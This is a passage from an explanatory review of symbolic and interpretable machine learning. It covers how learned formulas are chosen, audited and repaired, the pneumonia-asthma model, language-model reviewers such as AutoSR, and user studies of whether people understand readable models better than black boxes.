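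The network accordingly classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. To change this, the researchers added a rule:

horse family(x) and striped(x) and not black-and-white(x) → not zebra(x)

The network's agreement with this rule rose from 0.09 to 0.94 after five rounds of retraining with the rule as a constraint. On the quagga image, the score for "zebra" fell to 0.08, while the score for "horse family and striped" remained high at 0.97.

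The figure of 0.94 measures agreement with the rule under the meanings the network has learned for its terms. If the examples of "black-and-white" had mostly been monochrome photographs, the network might have learned to look for pictures with no colour anywhere, and a zebra standing in green grass would not count as black-and-white. The correction would then teach the network that this animal is not a zebra, and the agreement score would still be high. A rule of this form is also satisfied whenever its conditions are false, so the score could rise because the network had started to classify every animal as black-and-white. The quagga image makes that explanation unlikely for one animal, but Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report no accuracy for ordinary zebra photographs after retraining.

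A precise formula can also differ from what its user intends. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez summarise their earlier experiments on fairness and describe a rule under which a member of one group should default on a loan exactly when a member of another group does. Such constraints improved fairness measures on income, credit and reoffending data while preserving accuracy. But if the program averages over the groups, the rule only requires it to predict default equally often in both, so it could comply while picking out the right people in one group and the wrong people in the other.

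Before making a correction, a user can test for a mismatch by labelling some new images and comparing those labels with the network's. For "black-and-white", the images should include zebras in grass and monochrome photographs of brown horses, because ordinary examples would not distinguish the two meanings.

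## Checking and revising the finished model

A human-guided search usually ends with several models that fit about equally well. Someone has to choose one, look for faults in it, and then correct it or start again. In *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow*, Cox, Grundler and Li (2026) describe how they chose their model.

Cox and colleagues wanted formulas to replace a slow simulation of collisions between gold nuclei. The simulation's two inputs are X, the factor by which dense nuclear matter changes the chance that two particles scatter off each other, and K, which measures how strongly the matter resists compression. Its outputs, F1 and v2, describe the directions in which protons fly out. They also looked for formulas to infer X or K from F1 and v2.

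### Choosing from 25 runs

They ran PySR 25 times with a limit of 20 nodes, allowing only arithmetic and powers. From each run they kept the most accurate formula and the one with the highest score, which PySR calculates between neighbours on the trade-off front:

score = −(change in log error) / (change in size)

The score is based on how steeply the error drops as formulas grow, rather than on how small the error is. In the PySR demonstration with x0 and x3, the step from one node to three scores 1.26, and the step from six to eight scores 0.86. If the search had missed the correct ten-node formula, the three-node formula x0·x0 would have had the highest score, even though the eight-node formula's error is 14 times smaller. A user should therefore look at the whole front.

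Cox and colleagues then compared the candidates by these rules:

1. Reject any formula with a singularity (a point where it divides by zero) within the range of the data.
2. Prefer a higher R².
3. If the R² values are similar, prefer the simpler formula.
4. If two formulas are still tied but their surfaces look different, choose the one closer to the surface of a neural network trained on the same data.
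5. If that does not settle it, prefer the formula that recurs in more runs.

The fourth rule is reasonable because the network's results varied less between runs. But researchers who use it can't then count the formula's resemblance to the network as independent support for the formula.

The best of many runs also looks better than a typical one. For K at the lowest beam energy, the chosen formula had an R² of 0.48, while the average over five runs was 0.35.

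*DeepPySR* (Chen, Vinsen and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of formula with a rule that rewards accuracy and penalises size exponentially. The user sets the strength of the reward and the penalty. This makes the choice reproducible, but the rule does not account for whether a formula behaves sensibly.

### Units, limits, singularities and directions

Checking units reveals little about the collision formulas, because their constants can absorb any units. Checking for singularities is more useful. The formula for F1 with the highest R², 0.9993, is for a beam energy of 1,000 MeV per nucleon:

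F1 = (1.038 − 7.047/K − 0.0854/X)⁸

With K = 300, F1 is 0.56 at X = 1 and almost 0 at X = 0.1, but 127 at X = 0.03. Cox and colleagues give the range of X as approximately 0 to 2. The high R² suggests that no simulation had an X that close to zero, but a user who draws random values of X could easily get one.

Limits can expose a bad formula that fits well. Cornelio, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Combining data and theory for derivable scientific discovery with AI-Descartes*, searched for formulas for the amount of methane that sticks to mica at pressure p. Two of the results were:

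A: (p² + 2p − 1)/(0.00888·p² + 0.118·p)

B: p/(0.00927·p + 0.0759)

A differs from the measurements by at most 5%, and B by up to 13%. But at a pressure of 0.1, A gives a negative amount of gas, −66. B correctly gives zero at zero pressure.

The next check is whether each input pushes the output in a plausible direction. Chen and colleagues published this formula for diabetes:

GH·(0.12·HBP + 0.12·HC − 0.12·HA + 0.02·Age)·sin(0.04·BMI − 0.48)

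GH is general health, HBP high blood pressure, HC high cholesterol and HA heavy alcohol consumption. The paper describes these as established risk factors, but the minus sign means heavy drinking lowers the predicted risk. The sine peaks at a body mass index of about 51, so the predicted risk falls above that value. The exact peak is uncertain because the printed constants are rounded.

Their stroke formula contains a stranger term:

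(sin(3.14·hyp) + sin(3.14·res))^0.25

Here hyp stands for hypertension and res for type of residence. If both inputs are coded 0 or 1, hypertension contributes only because 3.14 is not exactly π. The sine of 3.14 is 0.0016, and its fourth root is 0.2. With π, the contribution would be zero, and with a constant slightly larger than π, the formula would take the fourth root of a negative number. Residence type also has the same effect as hypertension. Familiar variables do not make the function sensible, although Chen and colleagues say it matches known interactions between risk factors.

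The formula for body fat includes the sine of 738.74 times the neck measurement plus a small term. Changing that measurement by 0.1 takes the sine through about 12 cycles. For a weight of 180, this can move the predicted body fat up or down by 1.6 percentage points, a change that a doctor could not explain.

Whether one variable rises or falls with another can depend on what is held fixed, so an unexpected direction is not always an error. At 150 MeV per nucleon, v2 falls as K rises in the formula for v2, but K rises with v2 in the formula for K, which holds F1 fixed. Near X = 1 and K = 300, raising K by 10 without changing F1 requires lowering X by 0.0065. The lower X raises v2 by 0.0009 and the higher K lowers it by 0.0005, so v2 rises overall and the two formulas are consistent.

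### Beyond the range of the data

Cox and colleagues tested their formulas on a random quarter of the simulations, which covered the same ranges of X and K as the rest. This shows how well the formulas fill gaps between known points, but not how they behave further out. At 250 MeV per nucleon, for example, they chose

F1 = −0.173·X² + 0.763·X + 0.000394·K − 0.218

This formula reaches its maximum at X = 2.2, just beyond the data, and then falls. The fall may be real, or it may only reflect the use of a parabola. To find out, a user could run new simulations with a larger X. The user could also hold back the simulations with the largest X for testing, instead of a random quarter.

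If a trusted theory exists, a user can compare the formula with it far outside the data. Cornelio and colleagues did this for measurements of how motion slows a clock. Of these two formulas, the second fits the measurements slightly better:

−0.00563·v² and v/(1 + 0.00689·v) − v

The first formula has the same form as the usual low-speed approximation to Einstein's law. It stays within 2% of the law at speeds from 37 to 100 million metres per second, while the second stays that close only from 37 to 38 metres per second.

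They also extended the range of one variable at a time by a factor of ten. For the planets of the solar system, the search produced √(0.1319·d³) for the orbital period, where d is the distance from the Sun. This formula passed the test for distance but failed it for both masses. All the planets orbit the same Sun, and their masses are tiny compared with the Sun's, so the data could not show that mass matters. Data on pairs of stars produced √(d³/(0.9967·m1 + m2)), which passed for all three variables.

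### Repeated runs and near misses

A single run may make the results look more certain than they are. Over five runs on the smallest set of simulations (90 collisions), the R² of the formulas for F1 and v2 ranged from 0.80 to 0.99.

Formulas with similar accuracy can also suggest different physics. At 400 MeV per nucleon, the chosen formula was

F1 = X·(−0.204·X + 0.000386·K + 0.742) − 0.169

Here X multiplies K, so the effect of K grows with X. In the 250 MeV formula above, the effect of K does not depend on X. This difference may come from chance in the search rather than from an interaction that appears between the two energies, because at X = 1 the effect of K is almost the same in both formulas, and both have an R² of about 0.992. Fitting each skeleton to the other data set would be a simple way to check.

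The trade-off front hides many such alternatives. A formula that narrowly misses the front might still be the only one with the right limits.

*rEGGression* (de França and Kronberger, 2025) presents a tool for searching every formula that one or more runs have tried. It stores the formulas in an e-graph, a structure that groups equal expressions. For example, x + x and 2·x belong to the same group, and a larger formula points to the group instead of to either version. If a formula has three parts and each part has two versions, the e-graph stores only those six versions to represent 2³ = 8 complete formulas. In the paper's example, about 100,000 formulas describing a battery took up 200 megabytes.

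The user types short queries such as this:

```
top 5 with size < 12 not matching sin(v0)
```

Here v0 stands for any expression, so the tool lists the five best-fitting formulas that have fewer than 12 nodes and contain no sine. An engineer who expects a damped oscillation could instead ask for formulas that contain an exponential multiplied by a cosine. The user can also insert a new formula and compare its fit with the others.

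The tool also counts parts that recur across formulas. In the 10,000 best battery formulas, the most common pattern on the published list was v0 + v1, a plain sum that gives almost no information about batteries. A more distinctive pattern could be a useful clue, but genetic programming copies parts of successful formulas, so a high count does not mean that the search found a part many times independently.

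A formula may also rank low because the program fitted its constants badly. De França and Kronberger refitted one formula from several starting points and got scores ranging from −2.85 million to −1.62 million, where higher is better. Refitting a promising formula before rejecting it is therefore worthwhile. The tool has only a command-line interface, and it cannot yet search for formulas with consistent units or a required direction of change.

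### What a proof establishes

Cornelio and colleagues go further than comparing predictions with theory. Their system, AI-Descartes, asks an automated theorem prover whether a formula follows from axioms, the statements that a theory takes as given. Their example is Irving Langmuir's theory of how gas sticks to a surface. It assumes that the surface has S0 sites, that each site holds at most one molecule, and that at equilibrium molecules arrive as fast as they leave:

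k_on·p·(S0 − q) = k_off·q

Here q is the number of occupied sites, and k_on and k_off set the speeds of arrival and departure. If k = k_on/k_off, solving for q gives

q = S0·k·p/(1 + k·p)

For isobutane gas on the mineral silicalite, one formula from the search was p/(0.709·p + 0.157). A theory cannot imply these particular decimals, so AI-Descartes replaces them with unknowns c1 and c2. It then checks whether the formula follows from the axioms for some positive values of c1 and c2. It does when c1 = 1/S0 and c2 = 1/(S0·k).

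The proof establishes that the formula has a shape the theory allows. It does not test the fitted constants, so p/(5·p + 100) would pass as well. It also does not test the fit to the data, and this formula misses one of the measurements by 51%. Another candidate was never more than 10% off. Its shape matches a version of the theory with two kinds of site, but the prover ran out of time before reaching a result. A user who kept only proven formulas would therefore have discarded the better one, even though it had not been disproved.

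A proof is also only as reliable as its axioms. In the clock example, Cornelio and colleagues replaced the constant speed of light with a Newtonian assumption. The new axioms were consistent with one another, but they implied that moving clocks do not slow down. None of the formulas learned from the data agreed with these axioms, which was evidence against them.

A formula that satisfies correct axioms can still be consistent with more than one mechanism. Rewritten as 1.41·4.52·p/(1 + 4.52·p), the isobutane formula can be read as describing a surface that fills up to a maximum load of 1.41. The same form also describes how an enzyme's speed depends on the concentration of the substance it acts on. The rewritten formula makes the same predictions as the original, so the interpretation in terms of sites on a surface comes from the chemist's theory.

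Later systems use the theory in other ways. *Evolving scientific discovery by unifying data and background knowledge with AI Hilbert* (Cory-Wright, Cornelio and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that combines data and axioms in one search and returns a proof with the result. It works only if everything can be written as polynomials. *Bridging the Gap Between Scientific Laws Derived by AI Systems* (2025) describes AI-Noether, which looks for missing axioms that would explain a formula.

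### Inputs that mislead

The last question in the audit is whether each input belongs in the model. For the smallest set of collisions, Cox and colleagues chose X = 2.8·F1, which omits v2. In these data v2 tends to fall when F1 rises, so once F1 is in the formula, adding v2 improves the fit too little to justify a longer formula. The omission therefore doesn't show that v2 is unrelated to X.

An input can also improve predictions for a reason that makes the model dangerous to use. In the 1990s, a project to predict deaths from pneumonia produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk. The project's neural networks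 were more accurate than its readable models, but the team did not use them on patients because it could not tell what similar patterns they contained.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to these data with an additive model:

log odds of death = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + f3(heart rate) + …

The log odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of death. Each f is a curve that a person can plot, and a few other terms combine two inputs. Additive models are closely related to symbolic models. A reader can add the values read from each graph to calculate a prediction by hand, but the curves are stored as numbers, as in a KAN before anyone has named its functions.

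The new model also treated asthma as protective. Suppose a patient's total score without the asthma term is −2.2, which is a 10% risk. The asthma term adds −0.4, lowering the total to −2.6 and the risk to 6.9%. Caruana and colleagues could repair this by setting the term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not bias the predictions overall.

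Removing asthma from the data and retraining would have less predictable effects. Caruana and colleagues note that adding or removing a correlated input changes the other curves. The curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease, for instance, might take on part of asthma's false protective effect.

The other graphs raised further doubts. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A zero meant that nobody had measured the rate or that staff had assumed it was normal, so a reader who took the curve literally would have misunderstood what the input measured.

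Whether to correct such a pattern depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022) argues in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the original pneumonia model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict what will happen under existing care, but that a doctor deciding on treatment needs the repaired one.

### Redrawing a curve

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets experts make such repairs on screen. The user selects part of a curve and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise steadily or delete its effect. The program immediately recalculates the accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected region, or for a group such as women. It records every edit, and the user can undo any of them.

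The team's physicians tried it on two models. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk dropped sharply after the age of 100. This might have been due to the small number of such patients, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. The physicians did not want to deny these patients care without good evidence that their risk was lower, so the team raised their predicted risk to that of slightly younger patients. The team also set the asthma term to zero, while acknowledging that asthma might actually increase risk.

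The second model predicted which children needed treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its risk curve fell at very low blood pressures, where many readings are probably errors. The physician raised that part of the curve, preferring a false alarm to a missed case. Wang and colleagues point out that they might make the opposite choice for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms can do more harm.

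Seven data scientists also tried the tool on a model of loan repayment and disagreed about what to correct. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one because they felt a model should not punish people for having no debt. Another did not want to change it without asking a finance expert.

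### What an edit can miss

The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of the 5,000 people in the sample the team had loaded. It turned two correct predictions of survival into false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by 0.0004, too small a change to notice without looking at the affected group. Those 28 patients were disproportionately women, because women live longer on average. The tool displayed this, but someone still had to decide whether it mattered, and 28 patients are too few to show much about how the edit would affect the next hundred.

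A more basic weakness of the accuracy display is that a correct edit can make the model look worse. If the patients used for checking come from the same hospitals as the training data, those with asthma also received intensive care, so correcting the model's asthma term will lower its measured accuracy. Accuracy on such data can show what an edit changes, but not whether the new predictions would be right under different treatment.

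Editing one curve may also leave the same input affecting predictions through other terms. The 2015 pneumonia model had separate terms for age combined with cancer and for age combined with breathing rate, so flattening the age curve would not have made its predictions independent of age. Wang and colleagues say their safeguards cannot guarantee against harmful bias or deliberate manipulation. They did not report how patients fared with the edited models.

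### Language models as reviewers

An audit takes time, and some recent systems give part of it to a language model. *AutoSR* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two roles. A proposer suggests a formula, writes code and fits the constants. A reviewer then reruns the key calculations, examines the errors and checks for violated requirements or leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. The user can give the reviewer test data that is withheld from the proposer.

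The system uses the reviewer's score to help decide which line of investigation to continue. A formula that breaks a mandatory requirement cannot become the leading formula, however well it fits. At the end, the system writes a report that explains the leading formula and describes the next four candidates, so a person can examine the rejected alternatives.

AutoSR recovered the correct formula for all nine problems that Zhang and colleagues report, including three that twelve earlier systems had failed to solve. Zhang and colleagues chose the problems because they were difficult, and report one successful line of investigation for each. They did not run the system without the reviewer, so the reviewer's contribution is unknown. The correct formulas also fitted the data almost perfectly, which made them easy to recognise. With noisy data, the reviewer would have to choose among several formulas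 that fit well, which the experiments did not test.

Zhang and colleagues did not evaluate the final reports either. They warn that the proposer and reviewer may not judge independently, because both may rely on similar training. If the proposer favours a familiar but wrong law, the reviewer may find it convincing for the same reason. In Xie and colleagues' work, accuracy fell slightly when a language model chose which formulas to keep, but this may not apply to AutoSR, whose reviewer also runs numerical tests.

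### Changing a value during a prediction

All these audits examine a model before anyone uses it. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes models that people can also audit during each prediction. Such a model would pass its calculation through several checkpoints, each holding a value with a plain meaning. Later steps would have to use these values, so changing one would change the result.

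Yang's example is a program that handles refund requests. Suppose it reads a customer's complaint and fills in a refund of $900 for an order that cost $90. A person or a fixed rule could correct the amount to $90 at the checkpoint, before the program continues. If someone checked only the program's final message, it might already have sent the money.

Stammer and colleagues' image classifier already has one such checkpoint, a table of object attributes that a person could correct before the second network uses it. Yang argues that a large language model needs several checkpoints, because people can't tell from a single one which step caused an error. But Yang also thinks that making every part readable would severely limit how many concepts the model could represent.

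Yang reports no experiments, and nobody has built the symbolic vocabulary the proposal depends on, which must be broad enough for a general-purpose model. Reviewers would also still be unable to interpret the steps between checkpoints. A reviewer could see that the refund was $900 but not why. Correcting the amount would fix that customer's case, but the program could make the same mistake with the next customer.

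## Whether people understand symbolic models better than black boxes

An audit works only if the auditor understands the model. The physicians who repaired the pneumonia curves understood their model, but they were specialists, and each curve showed the effect of one input. Experiments are needed to show whether readers in general understand symbolic models better than black boxes, and whether human steering makes a difference.

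### The comparison the question requires

A complete test would compare four kinds of model: symbolic models and black boxes, each learned with and without human steering. People can steer a black box too, for example by marking the parts of an image that matter, as Stammer and colleagues' simulated user did. Suppose readers then try to predict the outputs of all four models, with these invented results:

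| Outputs predicted correctly | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic model | 60% | 75% |
| Black box | 50% | 55% |

Steering adds 15 points for the symbolic model and 5 for the black box, so 10 of those 15 points depend on the model being symbolic. Comparing only the steered symbolic model with the unsteered black box would show a gap of 25 points but not where it came from.

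The models also have to be about equally accurate. The first formula on PySR's demonstration front was the constant 4.432. Anyone can predict its output perfectly, but it doesn't describe any relationship in the data.

Some of the readers should be people who did not build the model. Builders remember what they meant it to do, and may predict that instead of what it does. InterPReT's users also learned their program's vocabulary while working on it, which outsiders would not have done. A simple remedy is to also give each participant's model to another participant.

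Predicting a model's output is called forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) used 20 such predictions per person in a task where background knowledge and visual intuition could not help, so anyone who did better than chance must have learned something about the model's rule. The study treats forward simulation as a minimal requirement because people who can predict a model's output do not necessarily work well with the model. Other tasks require people to find a change that would alter the output or to notice when the model is wrong.

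Researchers can run these tests even on a neural network if it is small enough. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) had people work through decision trees, logistic regression and neural networks by hand. The researchers broke the network's arithmetic into simple steps, with one page per layer. They then changed the input and asked for the output again.

### Why ratings and formula size are not enough

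In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked blackjack players to rate how well a neural network had explained its suggested moves. The group that received suggestions without any explanation gave an average score of 0.74 out of 1, the same as some of the groups that received explanations.

Preferences have a similar weakness. *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (2020) asked people, mostly computer science and business students, to choose between a black box and a readable rule that was anywhere from 25% less accurate to 5% more accurate. Their answers show how much accuracy they would give up for a readable rule, but not whether they could use it correctly. The ML-PIE and EvoMaestro studies also relied on users' own judgements of clarity or understanding.

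Formula size does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it can be misleading too. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, gave 78 cognitive science students four logic programs about family relations. Each program defined a relation under the meaningless name p, and the students answered seven questions about it. For roughly half of them, "great-grandparent" took eight rules with three conditions each. "Ancestor" never took more than four rules, but it used a rule that refers to itself:

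p(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), p(Z, Y)

The students averaged 6.2 correct answers for "great-grandparent" and 4.2 for "ancestor". Every student did "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have contributed, but they had also had the most practice by then. A symbol count leaves out the fact that a reader has to apply the same rule repeatedly.

Students who correctly named the "ancestor" relation averaged 5.8, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.1. This does not prove that finding a name helps, because students who understood the program would also have found it easier to name. Asking students to think of a name before they answered the questions did not improve their scores.

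### The same formula, shown and hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear formula. One version used two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and another used eight. Some participants saw the coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. The others saw only the apartment's details and the predicted price.

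For ordinary apartments, all four versions gave the same rounded prediction, so they were equally accurate. But the "black box" was a short formula that the researchers had hidden, so in Rudin's terms it was secret rather than too complicated to comprehend. The experiments therefore measure the effect of seeing a formula. A real neural network might be harder to predict than the hidden formula.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who could see the eight-input formula did worst, worse even than people whose formula was hidden. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this second result only in a later analysis,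 but it appeared again in their next experiment.

Seeing the formula did not improve decisions. People who had a model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying its predictions. Those who saw the two-input formula followed its predictions no more closely than those with the hidden eight-input formula followed theirs. They reported more confidence in it, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, which is another reason not to treat ratings as evidence of behaviour.

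The most surprising result was that people who could see the formula's coefficients corrected one of its large errors less than people who could not. The formula greatly overestimated the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. The result held in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average.

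One plausible reason is that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Another is that people stayed close to the number they had just written down. Those who could see the formula had correctly predicted a very high output. Those who could not seem to have assumed that the formula would allow for the odd layout, so they wrote down a lower number, which was wrong as a prediction but closer to a sensible price.

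In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of a visible formula disappeared. In the fourth, people no longer guessed the formula's output, but the disadvantage returned, so the guessing step cannot fully explain it. When the screen also showed a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, the difference was no longer significant. This supports the distraction explanation and suggests that a better interface can remove the harm.

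### Learned rules that help and learned rules that harm

Another way to test understanding is to see whether a learned model improves people's own performance. Muggleton and colleagues did this with an invented chemistry problem that had the same structure as "grandparent". They tested 43 students who knew the logic programming language Prolog. Of these, 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers out of seven. After seeing the rules learned by a program called Metagol, they averaged 5.24.

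Practice on the first test explains little of this gain, because 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.33. Part of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer. If five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, as in the family problems, guessing would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average. The students got fewer than that before they saw the rules, probably because they often answered "don't know".

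The students who had first struggled with the problem scored higher than those who saw the rules immediately, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, some of a builder's advantage may come from working on the problem.

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that learned rules can also do harm. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about islands and resources so people wouldn't recognise it. All the participants saw examples of right and wrong moves, and half also received explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned.

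When you can win in two moves, the rule is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. (A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.) To win in three moves, you must leave yourself exactly one pair, and after your opponent's reply you must have no pair left but be able to win in two moves. Written in full, this takes seven clauses.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, 29 in each group:

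| Position | Effect of the explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | no significant difference | – |
| Win in two moves | better play | 0.028 |
| Win in three moves | worse play | 0.005 |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window", under which a helpful rule must meet two conditions. One is that using the rule must take less mental effort than working out the answer from the basic rules of the game. The rule for one move doesn't meet this condition, because it is only an instruction to make the winning move.

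The other condition limits the number of possible programs among which a person must search to learn the rule:

mⁿ · p^((1+j)·n)

Here m is the number of rule templates, n the number of clauses, p the number of basic relations and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. The game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2. Four clauses therefore give about a million possible programs, and seven give about 34 billion. Ai and colleagues put the limit at two clauses for the online participants and four for a group of students.

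These limits came from what participants in the same study wrote about their strategies, so the results are not an independent test of the window. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because people already knew the game. The student group was also tiny, with seven people who received explanations and two who did not. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) builds on the same two conditions.

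People did worse with the seven-clause rule than without it, as they did with the eight-input formula. Both symbolic models were correct but complicated.

Neither study of learned rules varied how much people guided the learning. People supplied the templates in both studies, and in the game study they also supplied the concept of a pair. An earlier version of the game program learned without that concept. By Ai and colleagues' own measure, the earlier version's rules for winning in two or three moves take more mental effort than the later ones. Ai and colleagues did not show participants the earlier rules, so they did not test whether human vocabulary makes a learned program easier to understand.

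### Rules, weights and the data they describe

Symbolic models also differ from one another. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared decision trees with lists of weights in a study of 340 people. The trees and weights were simplified descriptions of small neural networks, one for wine quality and one for mushrooms, each with six inputs. They are therefore second models of the kind Rudin criticises, but participants would have had much the same task with a stand-alone tree.

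Weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. People predicted the output less accurately when they had to recall the rules than when they could read them, but having to recall the weights did not reduce accuracy. With both weights and rules, finding a change that would alter the output was harder than predicting it.

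Rawshan and colleagues also review earlier comparisons of the two forms, which reached contradictory results. A result for one symbolic form on one data set therefore does not show how readable symbolic models are in general.

### An expert's verdict on formulas

Most of these participants had no special knowledge of the subject. *Interpretable Symbolic Regression for Data Science* (de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which an infectious-disease expert judged the formulas. Eight symbolic regression programs learned to predict COVID-19 cases, hospital admissions and deaths in New York state. The expert rated the formulas from 1 to 5 on the statement "I trust this model". The final ranking combined this rating with accuracy and simplicity.

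The winning program, uDSR, produced a fairly simple formula for deaths, which was linear except for one interaction between inputs and predicted well. But it is impossible to tell how much the formula itself contributed to the expert's trust, because the screen also showed the program's name, its accuracy, a simplicity score and plots of its predictions. The expert might have given the same rating after seeing the same plots without the formula.

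The study used only one expert, who was also a co-author. De Franca and colleagues acknowledge that experts first have to decide what they consider interpretable, and that comparing many models is difficult. *SRBench++*, a benchmark by the same team, includes expert judgement because a model's size is only one of many things experts consider. Expert judgement makes the benchmark more realistic, but a trust rating does not show whether the expert could predict a formula's output or find a fault in it.

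### Explanations and partly readable models

Furby and colleagues tested models with one readable layer. A neural network estimates whether an image shows certain named concepts, and a second network uses only those estimates to give an answer. A user can read the estimates, change one and see whether the answer changes.

The main group was 104 people, mostly university staff and students, who played blackjack with advice from such a model. One model recommended the best move for 98.9% of its test images, and a weaker model did so for 81.3%. Players who saw the concepts chose better moves than players who saw only the advice (p = 0.042). The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.08, so the evidence is weak. Only 23 of the 52 players who could change concepts did so, and their moves were not significantly better.

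Furby and colleagues also studied 12 dermatology experts, who each diagnosed ten skin images. The model was right about seven of the ten. The experts agreed with the model 82% of the time when they changed no concepts, and with its original diagnosis 66% of the time when they changed a concept. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that changing concepts helped the experts to trust the model appropriately. But the experts may have changed concepts when they already doubted the diagnosis. Those who made changes were right in 78.6% of their diagnoses, compared with 78.0% for those who made none.

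Users' corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answer. The second network, which predicts the answer from the concepts, did not weigh them as people expected, and the screen did not show how it weighed them. A symbolic second stage would have let users check the weighing. Changing a concept also affects only one prediction, so it does not steer the model.

Users can sometimes benefit from a black box even if they can't read any part of it. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) had 236 people estimate house prices with the help of a black box. Some participants received explanations in the form of ranges, such as "the predicted price would exceed €400,000 if the floor area were between 120 and 140 square metres" (an invented example). Others received a single alternative value, a list of the most important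 inputs, or no explanation.

Among people who could see the prediction, those given ranges made smaller errors than those given no explanation. They were also more willing to let the model decide, which was often sensible because people tended to make larger errors on their own. The other explanations had no significant effect, but Röber and colleagues also found no significant differences between the types of explanation.

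The participants then had to predict the model's output for new houses, and none of the explanations helped. Ranges therefore helped with the task at hand but did not give people a better general understanding of the model. The study did not include a symbolic model for comparison.

### How much accuracy a symbolic model costs

On tabular data, interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate than black boxes. De Franca and colleagues report that in an earlier benchmark, SRBench, formulas were in many cases about as accurate as the best machine-learning methods. Garouani and colleagues report that interpretable models lose limited accuracy compared with black boxes that combine many trees. The CORELS list matched the accuracy of COMPAS, but in the pneumonia project, neural networks were more accurate than the readable models.

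The SRBench result needs some caution. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues point out in *Call for Action* (2025) that half of its general data sets were variations on a single family, which biased the results. They propose a more varied selection of 24 data sets, half of them from science, and compare 25 methods, none of which was best on every data set. All 25 are symbolic regression programs, so the new results cannot update SRBench's comparison with black boxes.

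The evidence is mixed on whether formulas predict better than black boxes outside the range of the training data. De Franca and colleagues cite a study in which formulas extrapolated better than neural networks and other black boxes. But in their own competition, most programs extrapolated badly on an artificial problem, and some did worse than predicting a constant. The true formula combined a smooth curve with a small sine wave, and the programs generally missed the wave.

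Using a symbolic program to control something sometimes reduces performance. InterPReT's programs drove at least as well as a neural network, but in one of Gumin and colleagues' games, a network scored far higher than the best short program.

Images and text are harder for symbolic models because they do not come with named inputs. Stammer and colleagues' two-part model beat an ordinary image network on test images, but the images were artificial and only the table passed between the two parts was symbolic. For open-ended work with text, no readable model is nearly as accurate as a large language model, so there is no equally accurate pair to compare.

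### Examining a model and using it

The best argument for symbolic models is that a person can examine the whole model before anyone relies on it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw the large coefficient for bathrooms in their model, realised that it would overprice apartments with many bathrooms, and chose their test cases accordingly. They note that this would have been much harder with a black box. Their participants were shown the same coefficient, but they were pricing one apartment after another and had no reason to look for faults.

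Critics can still doubt that ordinary users benefit from seeing the model. A warning about unusual inputs or a well-chosen explanation may be more useful than the model itself to a doctor or loan officer who handles one case at a time. Garouani and colleagues describe a study of public-policy decisions that found interpretable models no easier to explain than black boxes. The house-price experiment also shows that people can make better estimates without getting better at predicting the model's output.

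Auditors can search a readable model for places where it will fail. Users, however, need to make a good decision about one case, and seeing the full formula may make that harder. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it, though they did not test this.

The argument for auditors holds only if the model is small enough to examine. Ai and colleagues mention early decision trees for chess endgames that were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

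### Which parts of the comparison have evidence

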